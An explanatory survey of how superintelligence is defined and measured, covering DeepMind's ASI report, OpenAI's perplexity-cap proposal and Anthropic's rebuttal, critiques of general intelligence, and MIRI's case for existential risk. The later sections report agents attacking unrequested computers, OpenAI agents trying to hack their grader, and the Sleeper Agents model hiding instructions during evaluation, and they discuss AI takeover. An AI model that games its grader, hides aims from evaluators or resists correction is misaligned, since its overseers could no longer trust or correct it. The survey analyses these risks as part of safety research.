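Legg and Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. The report uses the 2007 measure only as background. That measure implies that intelligence is a continuum with AIXI at the far end, so the report treats an exact threshold as unnecessary and describes two regions of the continuum instead.

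They place AGI at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which corresponds to "Competent" in the Levels of AGI grid. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are already superhuman in many respects.

Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence, or ASI, as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The standard is the best result that any well-coordinated group could achieve if it recruited from the whole human population, whether that result came from one genius or a team of the ideal size. They explicitly exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which are each superhuman in only one field. They chose groups partly because a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which makes a comparison with one person rather odd.

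They compare an ASI to tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The ASI would reliably do better and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, that means outperforming 200,000 person-years of skilled work in a year or less.

The definition limits people to 2010 technology because the human standard would otherwise rise as tools improved. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at anything by building another ASI and asking it, which they could not do in ten years with 2010 technology.

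Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system counts as ASI if adding a large group of people makes no difference to its performance. They decided against it, partly because it could lead readers to think, wrongly, that people would be irrelevant. Someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

The chosen standard leaves a very wide gap between AGI and ASI. A system that reaches expert level across a broad range of tasks, but doesn't exceed it, would fall in this gap, even though, according to the report, it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. Top-expert-dominating AI could also fall there. Two forecasts of "ASI" may therefore use different definitions, in which case their dates aren't directly comparable.

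On a few problems, AI may already have reached the DeepMind standard. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, since 1859. An AI-written solution appeared in November 2026, and Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, described its effect on mathematicians as disarray. The comparison is imperfect because tens of thousands of experts never worked on the hypothesis full-time for a decade. Solving one problem also doesn't show that AI can meet the standard on virtually all tasks.

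### Why digital minds might get that far

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones. All of them grow as computing power does.

- Digital systems take in and produce information quickly. Today's language models can read several books in seconds.
- More computing power speeds up their thinking, either by running each chain of reasoning faster or by running many at once.
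- They can have much larger working memories, and current models already memorise large parts of the internet.
- They don't depend on one body. A system can move to a faster computer, perhaps even while running, or spread itself over several.
- Operators can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and can pause, back up and restore the copies.
- Copies can share experience directly. One copy can replay what another saw and did, or similar copies can pool the adjustments that learning makes to their parameters.

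The last two are probably the most important. A digital surgeon could pass on fifteen years of training to a thousand colleagues overnight, which a human surgeon can't do. The advantages on the list strongly support the case for what Bostrom calls speed and collective superintelligence, but have much less bearing on quality superintelligence. Speed and collective superintelligence may be enough to meet the DeepMind definition, which depends only on what a system can achieve.

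Machines also have disadvantages compared with brains. Brains use analogue computation, which could in principle need less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people have to form deep, compact ideas about the world because they exchange information so slowly, and that machines with fast connections might never need to. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough. They also stress that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, since physics and the inherent difficulty of some computations would limit it.

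### "Superintelligence" as a brand

Companies often use the word much more loosely. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The following year Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people achieve their own goals, which an assistant could do very well without outperforming anyone.

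In 2025, Microsoft described a path to "medical superintelligence" after its system diagnosed difficult published cases more accurately than a group of physicians, who had to work without colleagues or reference books. Even if the system had outperformed physicians who had those resources, the result would show only domain-specific superintelligence. A hospital could buy such a system without taking on any of the risks that worry Bostrom or MIRI.

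### OpenAI's proposal to limit the gap

Loose wording is a problem when companies propose to limit how intelligent their systems may become, though it does little harm in an advertisement. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that people at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley, were already debating such limits by early October 2026. OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November.

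In an OpenAI post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start from the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in control of the future. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They grant that competition between companies gives people choice and helps prevent power from becoming concentrated, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

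The argument for limits does not depend on misaligned goals. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the post's warning that even if developers aligned AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". On this view, the size of the gap between the system and human understanding is itself dangerous, because people can't correct a system whose actions they can't follow.

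The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI wants all laboratories to follow the same standards so that cautious ones don't fall behind. Constantin reported that OpenAI leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

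OpenAI's proposal binds nobody until the company names a first limit. Once it does, that limit would apply until OpenAI met the conditions for raising it, so the education writer Stephen Downes goes too far in calling the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Faisal also notes that the proposal gives governments no role. On the same day, Dario Amodei published detailed legislative proposals and committed Anthropic to specific delays. Landymore reported that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Those commitments are modest, but an outsider can check them against a calendar without having to define "smarter than people".

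### Measuring "smarter" with perplexity

OpenAI's limits require a measure of intelligence. The company suggests using perplexity, together with other evaluations, and calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist had made the case for this a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that most of modern AI builds on the results of one simple process, training a system to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. How well a system predicts should then be a good guide to its intelligence.

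Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. The model processes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The surprise at each token, in bits, is the number of times you have to halve 1 to get its probability, so the surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, with an average of 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that average, which is 4 in this example. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens at each step.

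A better model might give each correct token a probability of 1/2. Its average surprise would be 1 bit and its perplexity 2. A model that had memorized the text perfectly would have an average surprise of 0 and a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible. Researchers usually report the average surprise, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. The base of the logarithm only changes the units.

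Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's published log-perplexities fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

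Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the text is computer code the models had not trained on. It comes from OpenAI's internal codebase, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

The larger problem for OpenAI's purpose is that the scale has no human reference point. Having people predict text too would provide one. When Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tried this in 2022, people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. If "smarter than people" meant having a lower perplexity, AI would have passed that point before ChatGPT existed.

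A perplexity score also doesn't show what a model can do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, reproduces a comment by Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Perplexity can show that one model predicts better than its predecessor, but comparing a model with people requires other tests, and the comparison would rest mostly on those.

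### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss does not reflect the training that happens after pretraining. Developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well at tasks such as solving problems or writing code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly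 equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

The second drawback is that a company could easily get around the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. This model would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

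Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

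Independent evidence partly supports the first objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters are public and found that, among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be a considerable achievement.

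Comparing models from different companies is a separate problem because, as Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If a word carries 4 bits of surprise in total, a model that treats it as one token averages 4 bits per token, while a model that splits it into two averages 2, even though both predict the word equally well. Measuring surprise per character of a shared text would largely solve this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a suitable dataset fairly easily.

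*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models, because it rewards justified confidence as well as correct answers.

Larsen and colleagues still support a limit as one part of a wider system, because they think companies could improve an imperfect standard once they had one. Kaplan suggests keeping loss and adding three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are the more promising basis for a limit because they concern ways people might lose control, and a regulator could use them without deciding whether a model is smarter than a person.

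### Applying the definitions

The table applies three of the definitions above, and the looser commercial usage, to AlphaZero, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a company with tens of thousands of employees. The company's column ignores the requirement that a superintelligence be artificial.

| Definition | AlphaZero | GPT-6 Astra | A large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial usage: better than the best people in one field | Yes, at chess, shogi or Go, with a separately trained version for each | Arguably yes, on research problems with checkable answers | Yes. No individual could design an airliner as well as an aircraft maker can |
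| Bostrom: greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains | No. Each version plays a single game | No. It completes only about a fifth of freelance projects acceptably | No. It is ahead of individuals in its own business and ordinary in most other fields |
| October 2025 statement: significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason | No. At chess, for example, it is no better than its best player |
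| Genewein and colleagues: outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks | No. They exclude AlphaGo, a similar program, by name | No, though AI may have met the standard on a few mathematical problems | No. An organisation of this size is roughly what an ASI would have to beat |

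## Objections to the concept of superintelligence

The usual definitions of superintelligence compare machines with people, which makes sense only if the two are comparable. Some critics doubt that they are, arguing that people aren't generally intelligent, that intelligence isn't a quantity, or that "human level" isn't a definite level. Someone could accept all of these objections and still think advanced AI is dangerous, though they would have to revise parts of the argument for that view.

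### Are people general?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said human intelligence is highly specialised, though people think of themselves as general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers the public argument that followed with Demis Hassabis. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, LeCun and three co-authors (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argue that evolution made people good at the tasks their survival depended on, and that people mistake those tasks for all tasks because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

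Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is often considered the greatest chess player ever but is much worse than chess software that isn't particularly hard to write. So Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and humans are bad at chess. According to LeCun, this is because chess requires searching a huge tree of possible moves, and brains are too slow and have too little memory for that.

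Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. In his view, brains are general because their architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he found it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk sided with him. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people aren't general in Hassabis's sense either, because their memory, time and attention are finite and they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

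Both standards are extreme. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap home computer running a suitable learning program would also count as general. Most "possible problems" are patternless tables of numbers that nobody would ever want to learn, so failing at them is hardly a limitation. The invention of the 747 seems more informative than either standard, since it shows that people can master at least some tasks very unlike those they evolved for.

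Even if human intelligence isn't general, a machine could still be superintelligent, because Bostrom's definition only requires it to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. If human abilities cover a small range, the machine only has to cover that range, and Carlsen's example suggests that the best human performance within it may be far below what is possible. LeCun himself has said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent.

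### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by which tasks count and by whether the system can already do them or can learn to do them. Depending on the definition, the tasks that count are anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do.

They then propose three tests for a definition. It must be feasible, meaning the system it describes is possible in theory. It must be internally consistent, so a definition presented as general must describe something general. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

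They conclude that the leading definitions all fail. Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of matching a well-educated adult is inconsistent because adults aren't general. The Legg–Hutter measure isn't feasible because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" isn't assessable because the list of jobs to test keeps growing. Their table of failures also credits the same definition to Morris and colleagues, and there they reject it as inconsistent.

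The consistency test is mostly about the word "general". Anyone who fails it can delete that word and keep the rest of the definition, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't contain it anyway. Feasibility is a more serious matter, because superintelligence is not a threat if nobody can build it.

### The no-free-lunch argument

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that true generality isn't feasible, citing the no-free-lunch theorem, which is a family of results. In the best-known version for learning, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, a learner sees some examples and must predict the rest. Averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally, all learners are equally accurate on the examples they haven't seen. For yes-or-no questions, they all average 50%. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) describes another version, in which every learner fails on some tasks where other learners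 succeed.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example that shows why. Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. You learn that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. What does it turn 0 into?

Most people would guess 0, but the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that wraps around at 19, also fits all three observations and gives 9 for 0. In total, 19¹⁶ rules fit, or about 288 quintillion, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer. If all the rules are equally likely, the observations don't help predict the answer.

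The weak point in using the no free lunch theorem against general-purpose AI is the assumption that all problems are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that this assumption implies that training data contain no evidence about anything else. People couldn't learn either if that were true.

Almost all of the 288 quintillion rules have no description much shorter than a list of their values, but real data usually have one because the world has patterns. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested whether very different kinds of data share enough structure for one type of learner. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned to predict well even though the tables had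 no spatial structure for them to exploit. The researchers conclude that a learner flexible enough to represent many patterns, with a preference for simple ones, can do well in many fields.

That preference can't come from experience alone. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures that are each born with one fixed rule and die if they give a wrong answer. After three days of testing on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has a rule that fits. But if the original population contained all the rules in equal numbers, only one survivor in nineteen gets the fourth day's question right, which is no better than chance. Evolution must therefore have started with some rules more common than others, perhaps because simple circuits form more easily than complicated ones.

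Ebtekar and colleagues also describe an ideal learner that favours short computer programs. It would need unlimited computing power, but they see some evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it. The ideal learner can compete with any computable learner, but with a handicap, which can be large against a specialist with built-in background knowledge.

So the theorem rules out a learner that makes no assumptions, and specialists can still have an advantage in their own fields. It doesn't prevent a machine from outperforming people at everything people do, because human brains are subject to the same theorem.

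Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a specialist should outperform it. This argument would be decisive if nothing learned for one task helped with another. They accept that related tasks can help each other, but note that training on one can also damage performance on another. They doubt that one AI will ever be the best at folding both proteins and laundry, and cite AlphaFold as an example of what concentrating on one problem can achieve.

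They may well be right, but they are comparing two machines. A general-purpose model could be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein structures and still be much better than any biologist. It could also run AlphaFold.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI, instead of AGI. An SAI is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly the system acquires new skills.

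They admit that they haven't defined "useful", and leave the choice among economic value, social agreement and other standards to later work. Genewein and colleagues mention a similar restriction, to tasks of "current and future human interest", for readers who find the set of all computable tasks too broad. Learning speed can also vary by task. A system might learn languages in an hour and take a month to learn to fold shirts, so a single overall score would depend on how much weight each task was given.

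In terms of risk, SAI is hardly a milder idea than superintelligence, because "any task humans can do" includes breaking into computers, planning a war and persuading voters. The main difference is that an SAI need not have all these skills at once, which could make it harder to monitor. It might show no dangerous abilities when tested and acquire them a few days later.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect advanced AI to consist of many specialised parts, with engineers designing how they work together. That could be safer than a single system if people kept control of the coordination. But their definition doesn't require such control, and a well-coordinated set of specialised parts that outperformed people at virtually everything would be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

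### Does intelligence come in amounts?

Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that nobody has justified describing intelligence this way. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 expert definitions of intelligence, and no two agreed exactly. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence, for the purpose of discussing the new tests, as "what the tests test".

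Brock relies on an argument by Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement, that an attribute is a quantity only if its instances can be added as well as ranked, so that a larger amount consists of smaller ones. Length meets this condition, since two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres. An IQ score only shows how far someone is from the average of a reference group, so it is meaningless to say that a person with an IQ of 140 is twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. Geologists use a similar scale for hardness, which ranks minerals by which ones scratch which and has unequal steps. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, but diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

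One way to measure intelligence as a real quantity is by the money it earns. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Brock objects that a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation lowers the price of her work.

The classic defence of a single scale comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 he noticed that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a common factor, now called g. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, this factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores and predicts educational attainment and job performance well. Psychologists disagree about whether g is a real capacity that causes the scores, such as mental speed, or a statistical summary of correlations between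 them, which could arise because different tests draw on overlapping skills or because abilities help each other develop.

AI models have a similar common factor. Epoch AI, a research group, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, compared with 0.79 within a category. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on 10 benchmarks, and one factor explained 75% of the variation.

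These figures make current AI look more unified than it is. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which alone produces strong correlations. Test scores from a mix of five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds would correlate for the same reason. The common factor may also be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, its share on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived, though the later group contained only four models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found signs of a second factor, which is higher in models that are good at acting as agents but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics.

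### Is a ranking enough?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further than Brock and deny that there is a single ranking. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many goals and environments, and no principled way to decide how much each should count. They point out that without a single scale, intelligence itself can't be what grows exponentially in an intelligence explosion.

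The weight given to each skill can determine whether an AI ranks above a person. Suppose a person scores 5 at hacking, 5 at planning and 5 at persuasion, and an AI scores 9, 9 and 2. The AI is ahead if the three skills count equally, but behind if persuasion makes up 80% of the total. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that nothing settles which weighting is correct.

Now suppose another AI scores 6, 7 and 8. It beats the person under every possible weighting, and would still do so if any of the scales were stretched or squeezed, as long as higher scores still meant better performance. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial ordering, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. "Better than people at every task that matters" needs only a partial ordering, so most of the concept of superintelligence doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity.

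The word "greatly" is harder to defend. Lewis notes that a test that measures an ability only loosely can still support rankings, but claims about the size of a difference need an almost exact relationship between score and ability. One of his examples is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI.

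The size of a gap in ability has a clear meaning in one setting, a contest. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts their odds of winning. The best programs never lose to people, and someone about to play one doesn't need to know whether it is "a thousand times better". For existential risk, the relevant contest would be over control of the world, and nobody can repeat that contest enough times to produce a rating.

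Chilson and Schwitzgebel also raise an objection that a partial ordering doesn't answer. They expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside surprising failures, and think people will probably stay ahead at some things as long as human and machine minds work differently. Today's models already have this uneven mix of abilities. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, AI may never outperform people at virtually everything. It could still outperform them at everything needed to take control, or it could have a weakness that people could use to stop it. The outcome depends on which skills AI lacks, and we can't determine that in advance by defining superintelligence.

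### Which humans, and with what tools?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and because there is no agreement on which tasks to include, how to combine the results, or how much time and computing power to allow. He therefore considers the statement "this system is AGI" incomplete until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use.

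Majumdar proves that whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose AGI must succeed on at least 95% of tasks, and a system succeeds on 97%. If someone replaces 6% of the test with a task the system always fails, its score drops to about 91% and it no longer counts as AGI, although the system itself hasn't changed. The proof needs a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows, here 5%, so Majumdar overstates the theorem when he says that arbitrarily small changes to the mix can have this effect.

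This is a good reason to distrust announcements that AGI has arrived, but it is a weaker objection to the concept of superintelligence. A system that is better than the best person at each task is better than any reference group. The limit on resources still matters, because a system that needed $10 million of computing to win each argument would have little practical importance.

Majumdar also argues that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is AGI. He concludes that self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on a system certifying its own general intelligence. But AI developers make progress without such certification, by building a new model, testing it and keeping it if it seems better. An AI doing their job could do the same. The same kind of theorem also rules out a universal test for whether a successor is safe, which is a reason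 for concern.

The human standard of comparison also changes as people's tools improve, so Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with experts using the technology of 2010. That gives the term a stable meaning, but people facing an ASI in 2035, for example, would have the tools of that year, including other AI systems. A machine could therefore easily outperform the 2010 experts and still be outperformed by experts of its own time.

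The "human obsolescence" standard that they rejected, under which people could add nothing to an ASI's performance, does change as people's tools improve. They note that it could be a much higher bar if people can use AI to extend their own abilities far into the superintelligent range. That depends partly on whether the AI is trustworthy, because an AI secretly working against people wouldn't make them more capable.

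### What the objections would change

Some of these disputes are only about words: whether people deserve the label "general", whether the goal should be AGI or SAI, and which humans count as "human-level". Settling them wouldn't change what a machine could do to a power grid. LeCun bases his own view of the danger on a separate claim, that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are different things. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on the word "superintelligence".

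The objection to treating intelligence as a quantity weakens some arguments for existential risk. Forecasts that extend a line on a graph until it reaches "superintelligence" rely on the graph having meaningful units. The claim that AI could be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees, which suggests that resistance would be hopeless, is a weak argument without a way to compare the two gaps. Those who expect an intelligence explosion can avoid the problem by referring to something measurable, such as how much AI research gets done in a month. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to drop the single scale and consider a system's capability and its power separately.

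The threat from a single all-round superintelligence would be smaller if specialized systems were always much better than general ones, or if AI kept serious blind spots. The achievements of general-purpose models in 2026 are evidence against the first possibility, but their failures at ordinary freelance work leave the second open. A system could also be superintelligent by the 2010 standard without being able to overpower anyone, if people's tools improve as fast as the machines do and remain under human control.

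## The case that superintelligence is an existential threat

People who regard superintelligence as an existential threat do not need an exact definition of the term. Their arguments apply to any AI that people could no longer stop or correct, even if it remained worse than people at some tasks. They differ widely over how likely disaster is. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a chance of about 5% that one particular route would lead to catastrophe by 2070. Others worry less about a takeover than about people gradually handing over to AI everything that gives them influence.

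### Why MIRI expects catastrophe by default

Bensinger and colleagues present MIRI's case at length. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. AI progress won't stop at human level, so companies that keep going will eventually build a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, because it could not carry out long and difficult projects otherwise.
3. Current training methods can't make those goals the ones its developers want.
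4. A superintelligence whose goals leave out human welfare would have both a reason to eliminate people and the ability to do it.
5. Its developers would not get a second chance.

Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected result is human extinction.

The record of game programs supports premise 1. For premise 2, MIRI points to the chess program Stockfish, which works toward a win whatever its opponent does and changes its plan as soon as something blocks it. Bensinger and colleagues argue that any system able to finish long projects in an unpredictable world needs similar tenacity. They think early chatbots seemed aimless for the same reason they were bad at long tasks. Models have since become much better at long tasks, and some agents have attacked computers that nobody asked them to attack, so the argument looks like a good prediction.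 But it doesn't fully support the premise, because an agent could doggedly finish whatever job its user sets without keeping a goal of its own from job to job.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Developers train a neural network by adjusting it until its outputs score well, but they don't write goals into it or fully understand how the resulting network works. MIRI says developers "grow" AI systems instead of designing them.

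The score depends only on what the network does. Suppose a company trains an assistant by rewarding answers that human raters approve of. One network might produce such answers because it aims to help people, another because it aims for approval, and another from a jumble of habits with no single aim. If they all give the same answers during training, they get the same score, so training can't pick out the helpful one. Their behaviour would differ only in situations that training didn't cover, such as one where the system could take over the rating software. The OpenAI agents did something similar when they tried to hack the program grading them.

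Training would remove a wrong goal if the goal led to bad answers. But a system whose goal is approval will give excellent answers for as long as they are the best way to get approval, so training will not change that goal. Yudkowsky and Soares cover this subject in a chapter of their book titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 4*, lists among the chapter's questions whether training would remove a wrong goal, since such a goal should be a disadvantage.

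Geoffrey Hinton has compared choosing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution, and MIRI takes the comparison further. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, but it produced people who want other things, such as sweet and fatty food, and who don't care about passing on genes above all else. Those tastes reliably led people to good nutrition until they became clever enough to invent junk food. Bensinger and colleagues expect training to give AI systems preferences that similarly stand in for whatever developers reward, and expect those preferences to stop being reliable guides once a system is clever enough to satisfy them directly.

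Evolution is only one example, and AI developers have advantages over it. They can inspect a network, change its training midway and test for particular faults. Bensinger and colleagues accept that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but argue that both settle on the first simple solution that works well enough.

A slightly wrong goal may be harmless in a weak system but dangerous in a more capable one. Suppose one possible plan in 10,000 would be terrible for people but scores higher on the system's goal than any acceptable plan. A system that compares ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding a terrible one. A system with the same goal that compares 100,000 will almost certainly find at least one and choose it. This is why good behaviour in today's models doesn't reassure MIRI. A more capable system would also better understand which plans people consider terrible,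 but MIRI worries that nothing would make it avoid them.

MIRI argues that a superintelligence could kill people without hating them. Land, energy and raw materials are useful for almost any goal, and people need them too. People could also become rivals by building a second superintelligence with different goals. Even a system with nothing to fear from people might kill them as a side effect, if its factories multiplied so fast that their heat and waste made Earth uninhabitable within months. Bensinger and colleagues compare this indifference to that of builders toward the crabgrass on a construction site.

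Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, grants that a superintelligence may be misaligned, greedy and far stronger than people, but doubts that it would wipe them out. In his example, a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips needs zinc that people own. If it takes everything, people will produce less in future, so a patient system would take only part, much as a dictator who expects to rule for decades leaves farmers enough seed for next year. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the system or escape to a rival one, and that it gives little weight to the future.

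This assumes that people remain worth keeping. In response to a related argument about trade, Bensinger and colleagues point out that people replaced horses with automobiles and turned the surplus horses into glue. A system that could mine zinc more cheaply than people can would have little reason to leave them the land. Even if Thompson is right, the outcome could still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would survive under the permanent rule of a machine that took as much from it as was profitable.

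### Why developers may get only one chance

According to premise 5, developers can't rely on the usual method of fixing a technology after it fails. If a system can resist correction, the first serious failure may leave nobody to learn from it.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't visit to make repairs. The builders of Viking 1, a 1970s Mars lander, planned for this by letting it receive software updates by radio. In November 1982, ground staff sent an update to fix a battery problem, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, because the mistake had disabled the system they needed to undo it. An off switch for AI has the same weakness, since it doesn't help if the failure is that the AI prevents people from using it.

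Testing on the ground can also miss fatal problems. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics very well when it launched Mars Observer in 1992, but it lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that, under conditions no test on Earth had reproduced, fuel vapours leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted.

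Testing AI is also difficult because a safe experiment has to use a system that couldn't kill everyone if it tried, and a system that reasons well will know that it couldn't. Someone who handles ten dollars honestly may not be trustworthy with a billion, because they can tell the two situations apart. Bensinger and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic experiment, "Sleeper Agents", in which a model kept secret instructions hidden during evaluations. The experiment shows that a model can pass its tests while having a hidden aim, but not that models develop such aims on their own, because researchers deliberately trained the instructions into it.

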